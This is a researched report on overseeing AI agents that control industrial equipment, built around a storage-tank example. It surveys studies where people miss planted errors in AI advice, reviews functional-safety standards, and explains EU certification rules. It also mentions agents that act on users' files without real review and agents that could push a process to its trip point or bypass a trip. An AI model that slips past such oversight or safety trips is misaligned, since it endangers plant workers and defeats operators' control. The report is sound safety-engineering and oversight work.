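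In two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only alarms and procedures. In a harder fault that set off a flood of alarms, the AI did not significantly reduce errors or improve the outcome. Prioritising the alarms did reduce errors in that case, but this result came from one of about 30 comparisons between two groups, so it could be due to chance.

The recommendations resembled the plant's normal procedures, so the experiment measured how much sound advice helps and did not test whether operators would reject bad advice. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) also found that AI support improved performance and reduced mental workload, but warned that operators who depend on it may lose track of what the process is doing.

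### When the advice is wrong

Researchers test whether people reject bad advice by planting errors in it. Most of the experiments here involved programmers, medical staff or trainee teachers, so they are only a rough guide to how plant operators would respond.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a hidden defect but passed the basic checks that participants could run. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The result is most relevant to engineering agents, because PLC code can also pass simple tests while containing a dangerous fault.

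In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave wrong advice a quarter of the time. Participants overrode that advice in 44% of cases with one presentation format and 35% with another. Richer displays did not help them tell good advice from bad.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%.

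Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones.

If the tank's operator caught 39% of the agent's dangerous requests, the PFD of approval would be 0.61, far above the 0.1 that analysts commonly use for alarms. A trained operator may do much better, because checking one inflow is easier than checking a program, but the owner would have to show that the operator does.

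A better display may not be enough to make an operator's approval a safety barrier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

A more promising change is to have people decide for themselves before they see the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were less likely to follow bad advice. The tank's operator could choose an inflow before seeing the agent's choice, although this would take longer.

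### Testing operators with planted errors

An owner can run the same kind of test in a training simulator by mixing known bad recommendations with good ones and counting how many the operators reject in time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a useful design in which 35 clinicians each received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations, with the errors placed in borderline cases to make them realistic.

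For the tank, a planted error could be a request to raise the inflow after the pump has stopped, with a plausible explanation. The owner should choose requests that clearly lead to an overflow in simulation, because people often disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

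If the operators catch 54 of 60 planted errors, that is not enough to support a PFD of 0.1. The observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to 95%, so the PFD could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2. With 60 planted errors, the operators would have to catch at least 59 to support a PFD of 0.1. If they missed one in 20, the owner would need about 150 planted errors to support it.

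Even these numbers are valid only if each result is independent. If six operators each face ten errors, one careless person could account for every miss, and the results would be weak evidence about operators who weren't tested.

The test also has to count how many good recommendations operators reject, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two thirds of the overridden advice was correct.

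A test with frequent planted errors can overstate how well operators catch errors in the plant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. If one in 200 of the tank agent's recommendations is dangerous, a test with 60 errors at that rate needs 12,000 recommendations, which would take 200 hours in the simulator at one a minute. A more practical test could use several error rates and check whether operators catch fewer errors as the errors become rarer.

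The spacing of planted errors also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but an owner should still avoid revealing one planted error shortly before the next. Until the owner has good test results, the cautious choice is to give the operator's approval no credit in the tank's risk calculation.

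### Approval at machine speed

There is still a good case for keeping a person involved. Operators can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown, as Bridges and colleagues point out. They may also know things that the agent's data doesn't show, for example that a technician is working on the pump. They can also improve at catching errors. In the programming experiment, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the feedback, but planted errors may be useful for training as well as measurement.

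The main argument against having an operator approve every command is the volume of requests. If the tank's agent sends a request every ten seconds, the operator would have to review 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect. At that pace, a person could check 44 requests in a shift.

People who face too many approval requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't give the user enough information. These are reported problems, so they don't show how often approval fails. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a model to show that sending every action to a reviewer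 who gets tired can be less safe than sending fewer, but it did not test this on people.

Owners can reduce the number of requests by asking operators to approve limits instead of individual commands. The tank's operator could approve a level range of 1.5 to 2.5 metres for the shift and leave each change in the inflow to the run-time filter. The agent would need separate approval only for rare decisions, such as widening the range or restarting after a trip. The operator would then have time to check each request against an independent level reading.

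The owner must also decide what happens if no operator answers a request. An unanswered request for more inflow can expire, but a request for less inflow should take effect without approval, because waiting for an operator while the pump is stopped could cause the overflow.

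## What do functional safety standards require of AI?

If the operator's approval gets no credit in the tank's risk calculation, most of the protection has to come from the trip. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems like this one working correctly. The current edition of its main standard, IEC 61508, dates from 2010 and gives engineers no settled way to put a learned model inside a trip. Newer documents begin to address this, but the most important one is unfinished.

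### Failures with a probability and failures without one

A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at a time nobody can predict. Engineers can estimate the rate of such failures by counting them across many similar devices. The PFD of 0.01 for the tank's trip, for example, comes from such a rate and the time between tests.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation, and only a change to these can remove it. Suppose a tank overflows at 4 metres, and a programmer types the trip's limit as 4.9 metres instead of 3.9. The trip then fails on every demand. Replacing parts would not fix the error, and a second PLC with the same program would fail at the same moment.

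Nobody can estimate the chance of such a mistake as they would the failure rate of a valve. The draft of the next edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore prescribes methods for avoiding and controlling them, including a written specification, design reviews, tests of each software module and strict control over changes. *EN 61508-3:2010* (2010), the European version of the current software requirements, grades these methods by systematic capability, a scale that corresponds to the four SILs. Designers who meet all the requirements may claim that the trip achieves its target PFD.

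A SIL 2 claim therefore combines a calculation for the hardware with a judgement about the software. The judgement rests on long industrial experience that these methods usually produce good programs, not on a measurement of the program in question.

### Why a learned model fits neither approach

Suppose the liquid in the tank can foam. Both level sensors detect only the liquid beneath the foam, so foam could spill over the rim while they show a normal level. The owner considers adding a camera and a learned model that recognises rising foam and closes the inlet valve.

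The camera and computer can wear out, and engineers can estimate their failure rates as usual. The model doesn't wear out, but if it mistakes foam for a reflection in an image, it will normally repeat the mistake whenever it receives that image. Its errors are therefore systematic failures, even though they may look random to someone watching the tank.

A model's PFD can be much higher than its error rate in tests, because PFD counts only the cases where the protection is needed. For example, a model that classifies 9,990 of 10,000 test images correctly has an error rate of 0.001. But if only 20 of the images show foam near the rim and all ten errors are among them, the model misses half of the dangerous cases, so its PFD on those images is 0.5.

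The prescribed methods don't fit AI well either. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first verification problem TR 5469 lists is the lack of a specification. A conventional trip can be specified in one sentence, such as "close the valve when the level reaches 3.9 metres". Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which patterns of light and dark are foam, so the developer supplies examples, and the correct answer for an image unlike any of them may be undefined.

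Reviewing the code doesn't help much. The software that runs the model is ordinary code, but the model's learned behavior is in its parameters, which may be millions of numbers that don't correspond to steps in human reasoning. An engineer can't find and correct the part that handles foam at night, because the same numbers affect other decisions. Retraining the model to fix one mistake can introduce another.

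Testing also reveals less about a learned model than about a conventional trip. An engineer can see from a conventional trip's program that its decision changes only at 3.9 metres, so tests just below and above that level reveal a good deal. A learned model's decision can change at points that nobody chose. A slightly brighter lamp might be enough to make it miss the foam, and an attacker could search for such changes. Testing every input is impractical. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 40 trillion years.

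Training data causes another difficulty for safety functions in particular. A trip has to work in rare but critical conditions, and TR 5469 warns that new observations can steer a model away from these and towards common ones.

Some learned models avoid most of these problems. If training produces a simple formula with three coefficients, an engineer can check each coefficient against the physics of the tank, and ordinary methods may be enough.

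### Where each agent belongs in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A model can carry out all or part of a safety function, as the foam detector would if it were part of the trip. It can control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, as the agent does when it sets the tank's inflow. It can also help engineers design and develop a safety function. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can obtain a SIL by following it.

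It divides these uses into six usage levels according to how the AI can affect safety. The tank examples below are an interpretation.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A model that decides when the trip closes its valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the trip's level sensor |
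| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An engineering agent that writes the trip's PLC program |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | An engineering agent that writes the code for a safety alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller or language-model agent that sets the inflow |
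| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An assistant that summarises old readings sent over a one-way link |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI fully under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of the job, but known additional methods can cover the rest. In class III, no known methods are sufficient. The usage level and the class together determine what the designer has to do:

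| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and additional requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known |
| D | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts |

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development. An agent that kept learning while it ran the tank would therefore be acceptable only at level D.

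The tank's agent is at level C, because TR 5469's examples of that level include AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Its class is harder to determine. A controller based on a simple linear formula could be class I. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models, which include most neural networks, are more likely to be class II or III. A large language model would presumably be class III, since a plant owner can't inspect its parameters or control its training data.

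Taken literally, the table then offers no adequate method for a language-model agent that sets the inflow, even if a conventional trip protects the equipment. That seems too strict, because the report presents the table only as an example and includes protecting AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function among its three uses. It would be more sensible for the owner to show that the trip can cope with the agent's mistakes, using a deliberately high estimate of how often the trip will be needed, than to show that the agent makes few mistakes.

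The report allows the owner to claim level D instead if separation and control of the agent's behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. Blocking the agent's access to the trip's settings is necessary but not enough, because the agent can still drive the process to the trip point. Level C is therefore the safer assumption. If the agent could also change the trip's limit or bypass the trip, it would be hard to defend any level except A1.

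An assistant that forecasts alarms may also belong at level C, because operators who rely on it could respond later to an alarm it missed. TR 5469 assigns level C or D to simulations that help a human supervisor foresee the results of a decision.

The engineering agent shows another limit of the table. If a language model writes the trip's program, the model may be class III, but the program is ordinary code that engineers can review and test with established methods. How thoroughly they check the program should matter more than the model's class.

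Before the scheme was published, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, criticised it in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the classes depend on compliance with existing or future standards rather than on features of the technology, and that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. Both objections still apply to the published version. Two assessors who disagree about which methods are good enough could place the same neural network in different classes, and a foam detector gets the same usage level on a tank of water as on a tank of acid.

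### Building a case in three stages

For AI that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realisation principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. For a learned model, the second stage includes training, and the third is using the model in operation.

At each stage, designers choose the properties they want, identify the questions these raise, select methods to answer them and set acceptance criteria. For the foam detector, the work could include the following, with criteria invented for illustration:

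| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | The images cover the conditions on site | Film staged foam by day, at night and through a dirty lens | At least 200 foam events in each condition |
| Training | Small changes don't alter the decision | Brighten and darken test images | No change in the decision within 20% of normal brightness |
| Operation | Unfamiliar images don't lead to unsafe decisions | Compare each new image with the training images | The inlet closes if the image is too different |

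An overall argument then has to connect these criteria to the rule for what risk the owner may accept, such as the principle that risk must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. This is difficult because the principle contains no formula for converting 200 filmed events or a 20% change in brightness into a probability of failure on demand (PFD), so an assessor has to judge whether the criteria are strict enough.

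Depending on judgement doesn't by itself disqualify a learned model, because conventional software depends on it too. But engineers have decades of experience with how conventionally developed safety programs perform, and very little with learned ones.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearing publication. Voting on the final drafts of its general, hardware and software parts closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later, IEC (2026) still listed the general part as in development and gave no result for the vote. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, but its *Standards Development* page gives a wrong date for an earlier draft, so the forecast may be out of date.

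The 2025 draft of the general part uses the technology classes from TR 5469. The draft applies to class I software without special conditions, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, but a note says that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

That note could mislead buyers. A supplier could truthfully say that its foam detector runs on SIL 3 hardware even if the model is class III. Buyers would learn that the computer is reliable, but not how often the model fails to detect foam.

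The draft software part is less clear. According to the consultation text published by the British standards body BSI, it applies to class I, but the text then mentions classes II and III without any condition. This could mean that class III is covered, but the wording is so garbled that the version in the general part is a better guide. IEC also explains in this draft that its requirements on the use of AI are limited to references to outside guidance.

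The final wording may differ from the draft. IEC's summary of the final general part still describes AI as a clarification of the scope, much as the draft did, but its summary of the final software part no longer lists AI among the main changes. Neither summary includes the rules for individual classes, so the condition on class II remains unconfirmed.

TS 22440 has three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses as TR 5469 and extend the third to AI that verifies safety functions. Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 will give examples.

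None of the three parts appears to be published. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed on 10 or 11 April 2026; the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute gives both dates. Entries for Parts 1 and 2 from January 2025 show only that ISO and IEC registered the projects in May 2024, so both have probably advanced since. If the third edition is published before they are and keeps the draft's condition, designers of class II systems will have to meet requirements that aren't yet final.

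For engineering agents, a new annex on software tools may matter more than the clauses on AI. For tools that engineers use during development, it covers how a tool could introduce or miss faults, what evidence supports confidence in it and how users control its versions. An agent that writes PLC code would presumably count as such a tool. The draft definitions from IEC also distinguish direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which depends on another tool. An engineer who works through the trip's program by hand verifies it directly. If a second AI agent reviews the program instead, the result depends on that agent too.

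### Should AI be allowed inside the trip?

The cautious position is to protect the process with a conventional safety function that contains no AI. Engineers can then test the trip without understanding the agent. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends a precautionary approach where an accident could be severe and the uncertainty is high.

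ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021) is narrower still. It explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment if the learning is designed to act within specific limits. It doesn't cover machine learning designed to act beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, or AI in safety systems. The report is about machinery, so it applies to the tank only by analogy. An agent restricted to an inflow of 0 to 1.5 cubic metres a minute would be within its scope, but one that could widen its own range would not.

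The argument for allowing AI in safety functions is that a ban could leave plants unprotected from dangers that conventional sensors can't detect. TR 5469 considers AI for these functions because it could offer new ways to reduce risk. The Institution of Engineering and Technology accepts that learned models can't follow the methods in conventional standards, and suggests that designers make up for this with alternative safety arguments. It also notes that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI, so these arguments may be hard to judge.

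Designers can reduce how much depends on the model. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three arrangements from a draft of TR 5469. A conventional back-up can take over, as in the Simplex arrangement, or a supervisor can restrict the model to safe actions, as a shield does. If neither is possible, several models can vote on each decision. They should differ in their training data, sensors and development teams, because similar models are likely to make the same mistakes.

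The AI foam detector could lower the tank's total risk if it doesn't close the inlet by mistake too often. Suppose foam overflows the tank 0.01 times a year and no existing barrier can stop it. A model that misses one case in five would cut this to 0.002. If it also closes the inlet by mistake ten times a year, and each restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a spill, that adds 0.001, for a total of 0.003 spills a year, less than a third of the original figure. With 100 mistaken closures a year, the total would be 0.012, and the tank would be safer without the detector.

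A detector that misses one case in five has a PFD of 0.2, which is too high even for SIL 1. The owner can still benefit from it without making it part of the trip. If the detector can only close the inlet, and can never open it or delay the trip, it can operate as an extra measure that gets no credit in the risk calculation. TR 5469 allows for this at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

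This doesn't help an owner who needs the credit. If a foam spill would force an evacuation, 0.003 a year is still 30 times the highest frequency the owner could defend. A better model might one day reduce the frequency enough, but its designers would need a way to prove its PFD. A simpler option is to follow IEC 61508 in putting inherently safe design ahead of protective devices. The owner could fit a taller tank, or keep the level low enough that the foam can't reach the rim.

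## What do certificates and legal approvals attest?

The owner of a storage tank can rarely check the circuits of a level sensor or the training of an AI agent, so owners rely on certificates and on the maker's declaration that a product is legal to sell. Both result from a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that a product or system meets stated requirements. How useful these documents are to the owner depends on what the assessor examined, which may be a single valve or the company that made it, but is seldom the whole tank with the agent in control.

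### What each scheme examines

Most certification in this field is voluntary, although customers often demand it. Private companies carry out the assessments. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), organisations such as the TÜVs, a group of inspection companies, often assess safety components. IEC 61508 isn't harmonised under any EU directive, so a SIL certificate doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a product meets EU law.

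| What the assessor examines | Scheme | Main evidence | Usual validity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component's reliability | SIL certificate under IEC 61508 | Failure analysis, tests, development records | Often three to five years, for named versions | The other devices in the loop and the owner's maintenance |
| A component's security | IEC 62443-4-2 | Tests of functions such as login and access control | Set by the certifier, for named versions | Passwords and settings on site |
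| A development process | IEC 62443-4-1 | Written procedures and samples of the maker's work | Commonly three years | Whether a particular product is secure |
| A control system | IEC 62443-3-3 | Tests of the assembled system's security functions | Set by the certifier, for a named configuration | Later changes, and the site itself if the test took place elsewhere |
| An organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, interviews | Three years, with yearly audits | Whether any one AI system works safely |
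| An AI system | Private schemes of bodies such as TÜV, UL and DNV | Design, data and test records | Varies | Anything outside the stated use |

Certificates for organisations and processes are the easiest to misread. If the supplier of the tank's agent has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has checked that the company assesses the risks of its AI products, assigns responsibility for them and follows up problems. The auditor hasn't tested the agent on a tank, and the company could follow every procedure and still sell an agent that overfills a tank.

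Schemes that assess individual AI systems come closer to what the owner wants to know. TÜV Austria audits machine-learning applications against a catalogue of requirements. DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products written mainly for self-driving vehicles, both call for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The certificate can't cover more than that argument does. If the supplier claims only that the agent keeps the level between 1.5 and 2.5 metres while all sensors work, the owner learns nothing from the certificate about what happens when a sensor sticks.

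### From a SIL certificate to a working trip

To get a SIL 2 certificate for the trip's level sensor, its maker gives the certifier an analysis of how each part can fail, test results, records of the development process and a safety manual for users. The certifier checks these, usually audits the maker, and issues a certificate for particular hardware and software versions. The industry then calls the sensor a "compliant item", and Gofore notes that companies in other sectors can use such items too.

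The tank's trip also needs a logic unit and a shut-off valve, each with its own certificate for SIL 2 or better. Suppose that with yearly tests the sensor has a PFD of 0.003, the logic unit 0.0005 and the valve 0.0065. Each value is in the SIL 2 band or better, but the trip fails if any one device fails, so the owner has to add the three values. The total is 0.01, just outside the SIL 2 band, so the trip as a whole is only SIL 1.

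The certificates are also valid only under the conditions in the safety manuals, and maintaining those is the owner's job. An agent can upset several of them without ever writing to the trip:

| Condition of use | The owner's task | How an agent could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| A test every year | Schedule the tests and keep records | Running without pauses leaves fewer chances to test |
| A liquid that suits the sensor | Compare the tank's contents with the manual | Faster filling makes the liquid foam |
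| A valve that closes in 30 seconds | Set the trip point low enough for the highest inflow | The agent uses a higher inflow than the designer assumed |
| No more than one demand a year | Count the demands | The agent keeps the level close to the trip point |
| A named software version | Control updates | An engineering agent installs a newer version |

If the owner tests the trip every two years instead of every year, for example, its PFD doubles to 0.02.

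The valve's closing time shows why the certifier can't check these conditions in advance. With the pump stopped and the agent's inflow at its maximum of 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the level rises another 19 centimetres while the valve closes. The trip therefore has to act at 3.81 metres or lower, not at 3.9. The valve's maker doesn't know the size of the tank or what the agent may do, so only the owner, or an engineer working for the owner, can combine these figures.

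### Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation

The EU makes some assessments compulsory. Its main law for industrial equipment is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Certificates under the old directive remain valid until they expire. The regulation covers machinery and safety components, including software. A tank's outlet pump is machinery. The static tank alone is not, though the tank, pump, valve and controls could together count as one machine if they function as an integral whole. A company that builds such a machine for its own use has the same duties as a manufacturer who sells one.

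For most machinery, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone and then applies the CE mark, so the mark is often the manufacturer's own declaration, without an outside test. Six categories require a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has authorised. Two of them involve AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such safety systems built in. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that manufacturers must use a notified body in these categories.

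On the tank, the foam detector could belong in this group if its purpose is to protect people. The agent that sets the inflow probably doesn't, because its job is control rather than safety, so its maker could do the assessment alone. The control system would still have to meet the regulation's general requirements. Errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If the system has self-evolving behaviour, it must also stay within its defined task, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

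A notified body can approve a design by type-examination, in which it studies the technical documents and examines a representative specimen. The certificate lasts at most five years. If nothing relevant has changed by then, the body renews it without repeating the tests. The body can release its evaluation report only with the manufacturer's agreement, so a plant owner may see the certificate but not the evidence for it.

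The largest uncertainty is what "self-evolving" means, since the European Parliament and Council did not define it. In *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, the testing company Intertek interprets the term broadly, saying that a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek (2025) also points out that most deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so a narrow reading would exempt most of them. Intertek would gain business from the broad reading, but there is a good argument for it. Under the narrow reading, compulsory assessment would apply mainly to models that keep learning in operation, which TR 5469 already rules out for safety functions.

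The choice of reading may matter less for some products, such as logic units that ensure safety functions. These are in a separate category, which manufacturers may assess without a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The law presumes that manufacturers who follow these European standards comply with the requirements they cover. A foam detector with a fixed model could count as such a logic unit, and it would then need a notified body unless a suitable standard existed. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing standards under the regulation. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of the art until harmonised standards appear.

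The European Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually settle the meaning, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the first four chapters, including one on cybersecurity, on 5 November 2026. As of October, the drafting group had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

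### How the Omnibus divides machinery from the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It originally applied directly to AI safety components in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

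Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's summary still groups machinery with the products whose AI Act duties begin on that date, which misleads readers about where manufacturers' obligations will be set out.

Other equipment in process plants did not move. AI in pressure vessels, for example, can still come directly under the AI Act:

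| AI in the plant | Main EU rules | Date | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component of machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | If it is "self-evolving", and in some other cases |
| Safety component of pressure equipment | AI Act and pressure equipment rules | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act's duties | If the pressure equipment itself needs one |
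| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Control agent in machinery, with no safety function | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Generally no |

The AI Act's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include chemical plants. The same agent on the same tank could therefore be subject to different legal requirements at a waterworks and at a chemical plant, even though a spill at the chemical plant might be far worse.

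*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes industrial AI as the issue that nearly derailed the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated product sectors because they already had their own safety laws. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the result for machinery and claims that it saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a machinery manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

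Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that machinery has no equivalent AI rules until the Commission writes them. This is right about subjects such as training data, but the Machinery Regulation has some requirements for self-evolving systems, including a one-year record of safety-related decisions. The AI Act's duties for AI in products would not have begun before August 2027 either. The lack of equivalent rules will become more serious if the Commission misses its 2028 deadline.

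The Omnibus also changed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. AI that serves solely for the non-safety aspects of automation or optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This test is hard to apply to a control agent. At a waterworks, an agent that spills clean water into a drain endangers nobody, but one that controls chlorine dosing could poison people. Its supplier might argue that a separate trip removes the danger. I think the assessor should judge the agent's failure as if the trip weren't there, because otherwise a better trip would reduce how much the agent had to be examined.

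Systems already on the market are also exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, and under the Omnibus a supplier can keep selling new units of the same type and model on the same terms. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who calls the exemption a loophole and fears that companies will rush risky systems to market. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because a supplier who knows of a weakness in an exempt agent may hesitate to retrain it if the new model would bring the full set of duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

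The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software with digital connections. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main requirements, which include secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Makers can assess most of these products themselves, with exceptions such as firewalls. The CE mark on an agent will then also mean that its maker claims it is secure, which is different from a claim that it controls a tank safely.

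### When a model update counts as a substantial modification

Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, made after a machine is on the market or in use. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require either added protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including a new conformity assessment.

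Suppose the tank and its equipment count as one machine, and the owner adds an agent that the machine's manufacturer never planned for. Upsets rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. If the existing trip is still good enough, adding the agent is probably not a substantial modification. If the owner has to add a sensor and reprogram the trip to handle the extra upsets, it probably is, and the owner legally becomes the manufacturer. The owner has to repeat the risk calculation to find out which case applies.

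If the manufacturer supplied the agent and described a yearly model update from the start, the update is foreseen, so it isn't a substantial modification even if the new model behaves worse. A manufacturer could try to exploit this by describing future updates very broadly, but it remains responsible for the product. If a type-examination certificate covers the model, any change that may affect conformity needs additional approval from the notified body.

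The AI Act uses a different test, under which a change counts if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Letting an assistant control the inlet valve when it was meant only to forecast alarms would alter its purpose, even if nobody retrained the model. The separate exemption for older systems ends with a "significant" design change, and the Omnibus does not set a threshold for model updates. The Cyber Resilience Act's test also covers intended purpose and compliance, but only compliance with security requirements, and a routine security patch doesn't normally count.

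SIL certificates apply to named software versions, and the certifier must approve each new version before the certificate covers it. This arrangement works much better for a level sensor whose software changes every few years than for a language model whose supplier updates it every few months.

### Japan's guidelines and nuclear regulation

Japan's industry, labour and fire authorities issued guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The plant owner and the AI supplier first define what the AI has to achieve in the plant, then set targets for its outputs, then set requirements for the training data and the model. For the foam detector, they would decide how many spills are tolerable, then how many cases of foam the model may miss, then which training images it needs. They record the results in a standard form. The guidelines are voluntary, and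 no outside body issues a certificate. However, the owner takes part in the reasoning, whereas a European notified body may keep its report confidential.

Nuclear regulators examine the particular plant as well as its components, and have a stricter test for changes. Under the American rule 10 CFR 50.59, an operator needs approval before making a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed. If this rule covered the tank, an agent that raised overflows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year would need approval even if the trip stayed the same, whereas it might need none under the Machinery Regulation. The nuclear rule is tied more directly to risk, but applying it to every model update would be slow and expensive.

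The nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint advice in 2024 that asks AI developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person. The advice lists considerations, so following it doesn't amount to approval.

### Can anyone certify a language-model agent for industrial control?

IEC 61508, IEC 62443, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU laws contain no agreed criteria for declaring a language-model agent safe to control industrial equipment, so certificates and approvals under them do not attest to this. A private certifier could still approve an agent against its own criteria, and may already have done so, since no central register lists every private certificate.

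Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act will apply for authorisation using a list of codes, one of which covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". This code describes what a body is competent to assess, rather than setting a test for agents to pass. The body also needs a code for the type of product or use, and the list has none for machinery, which the Omnibus removed, or for critical infrastructure, where suppliers assess their own systems. As the list stands, no notified body could use the agentic code to assess the tank's agent, although one might use it for an agent that serves as a safety component in pressure equipment.

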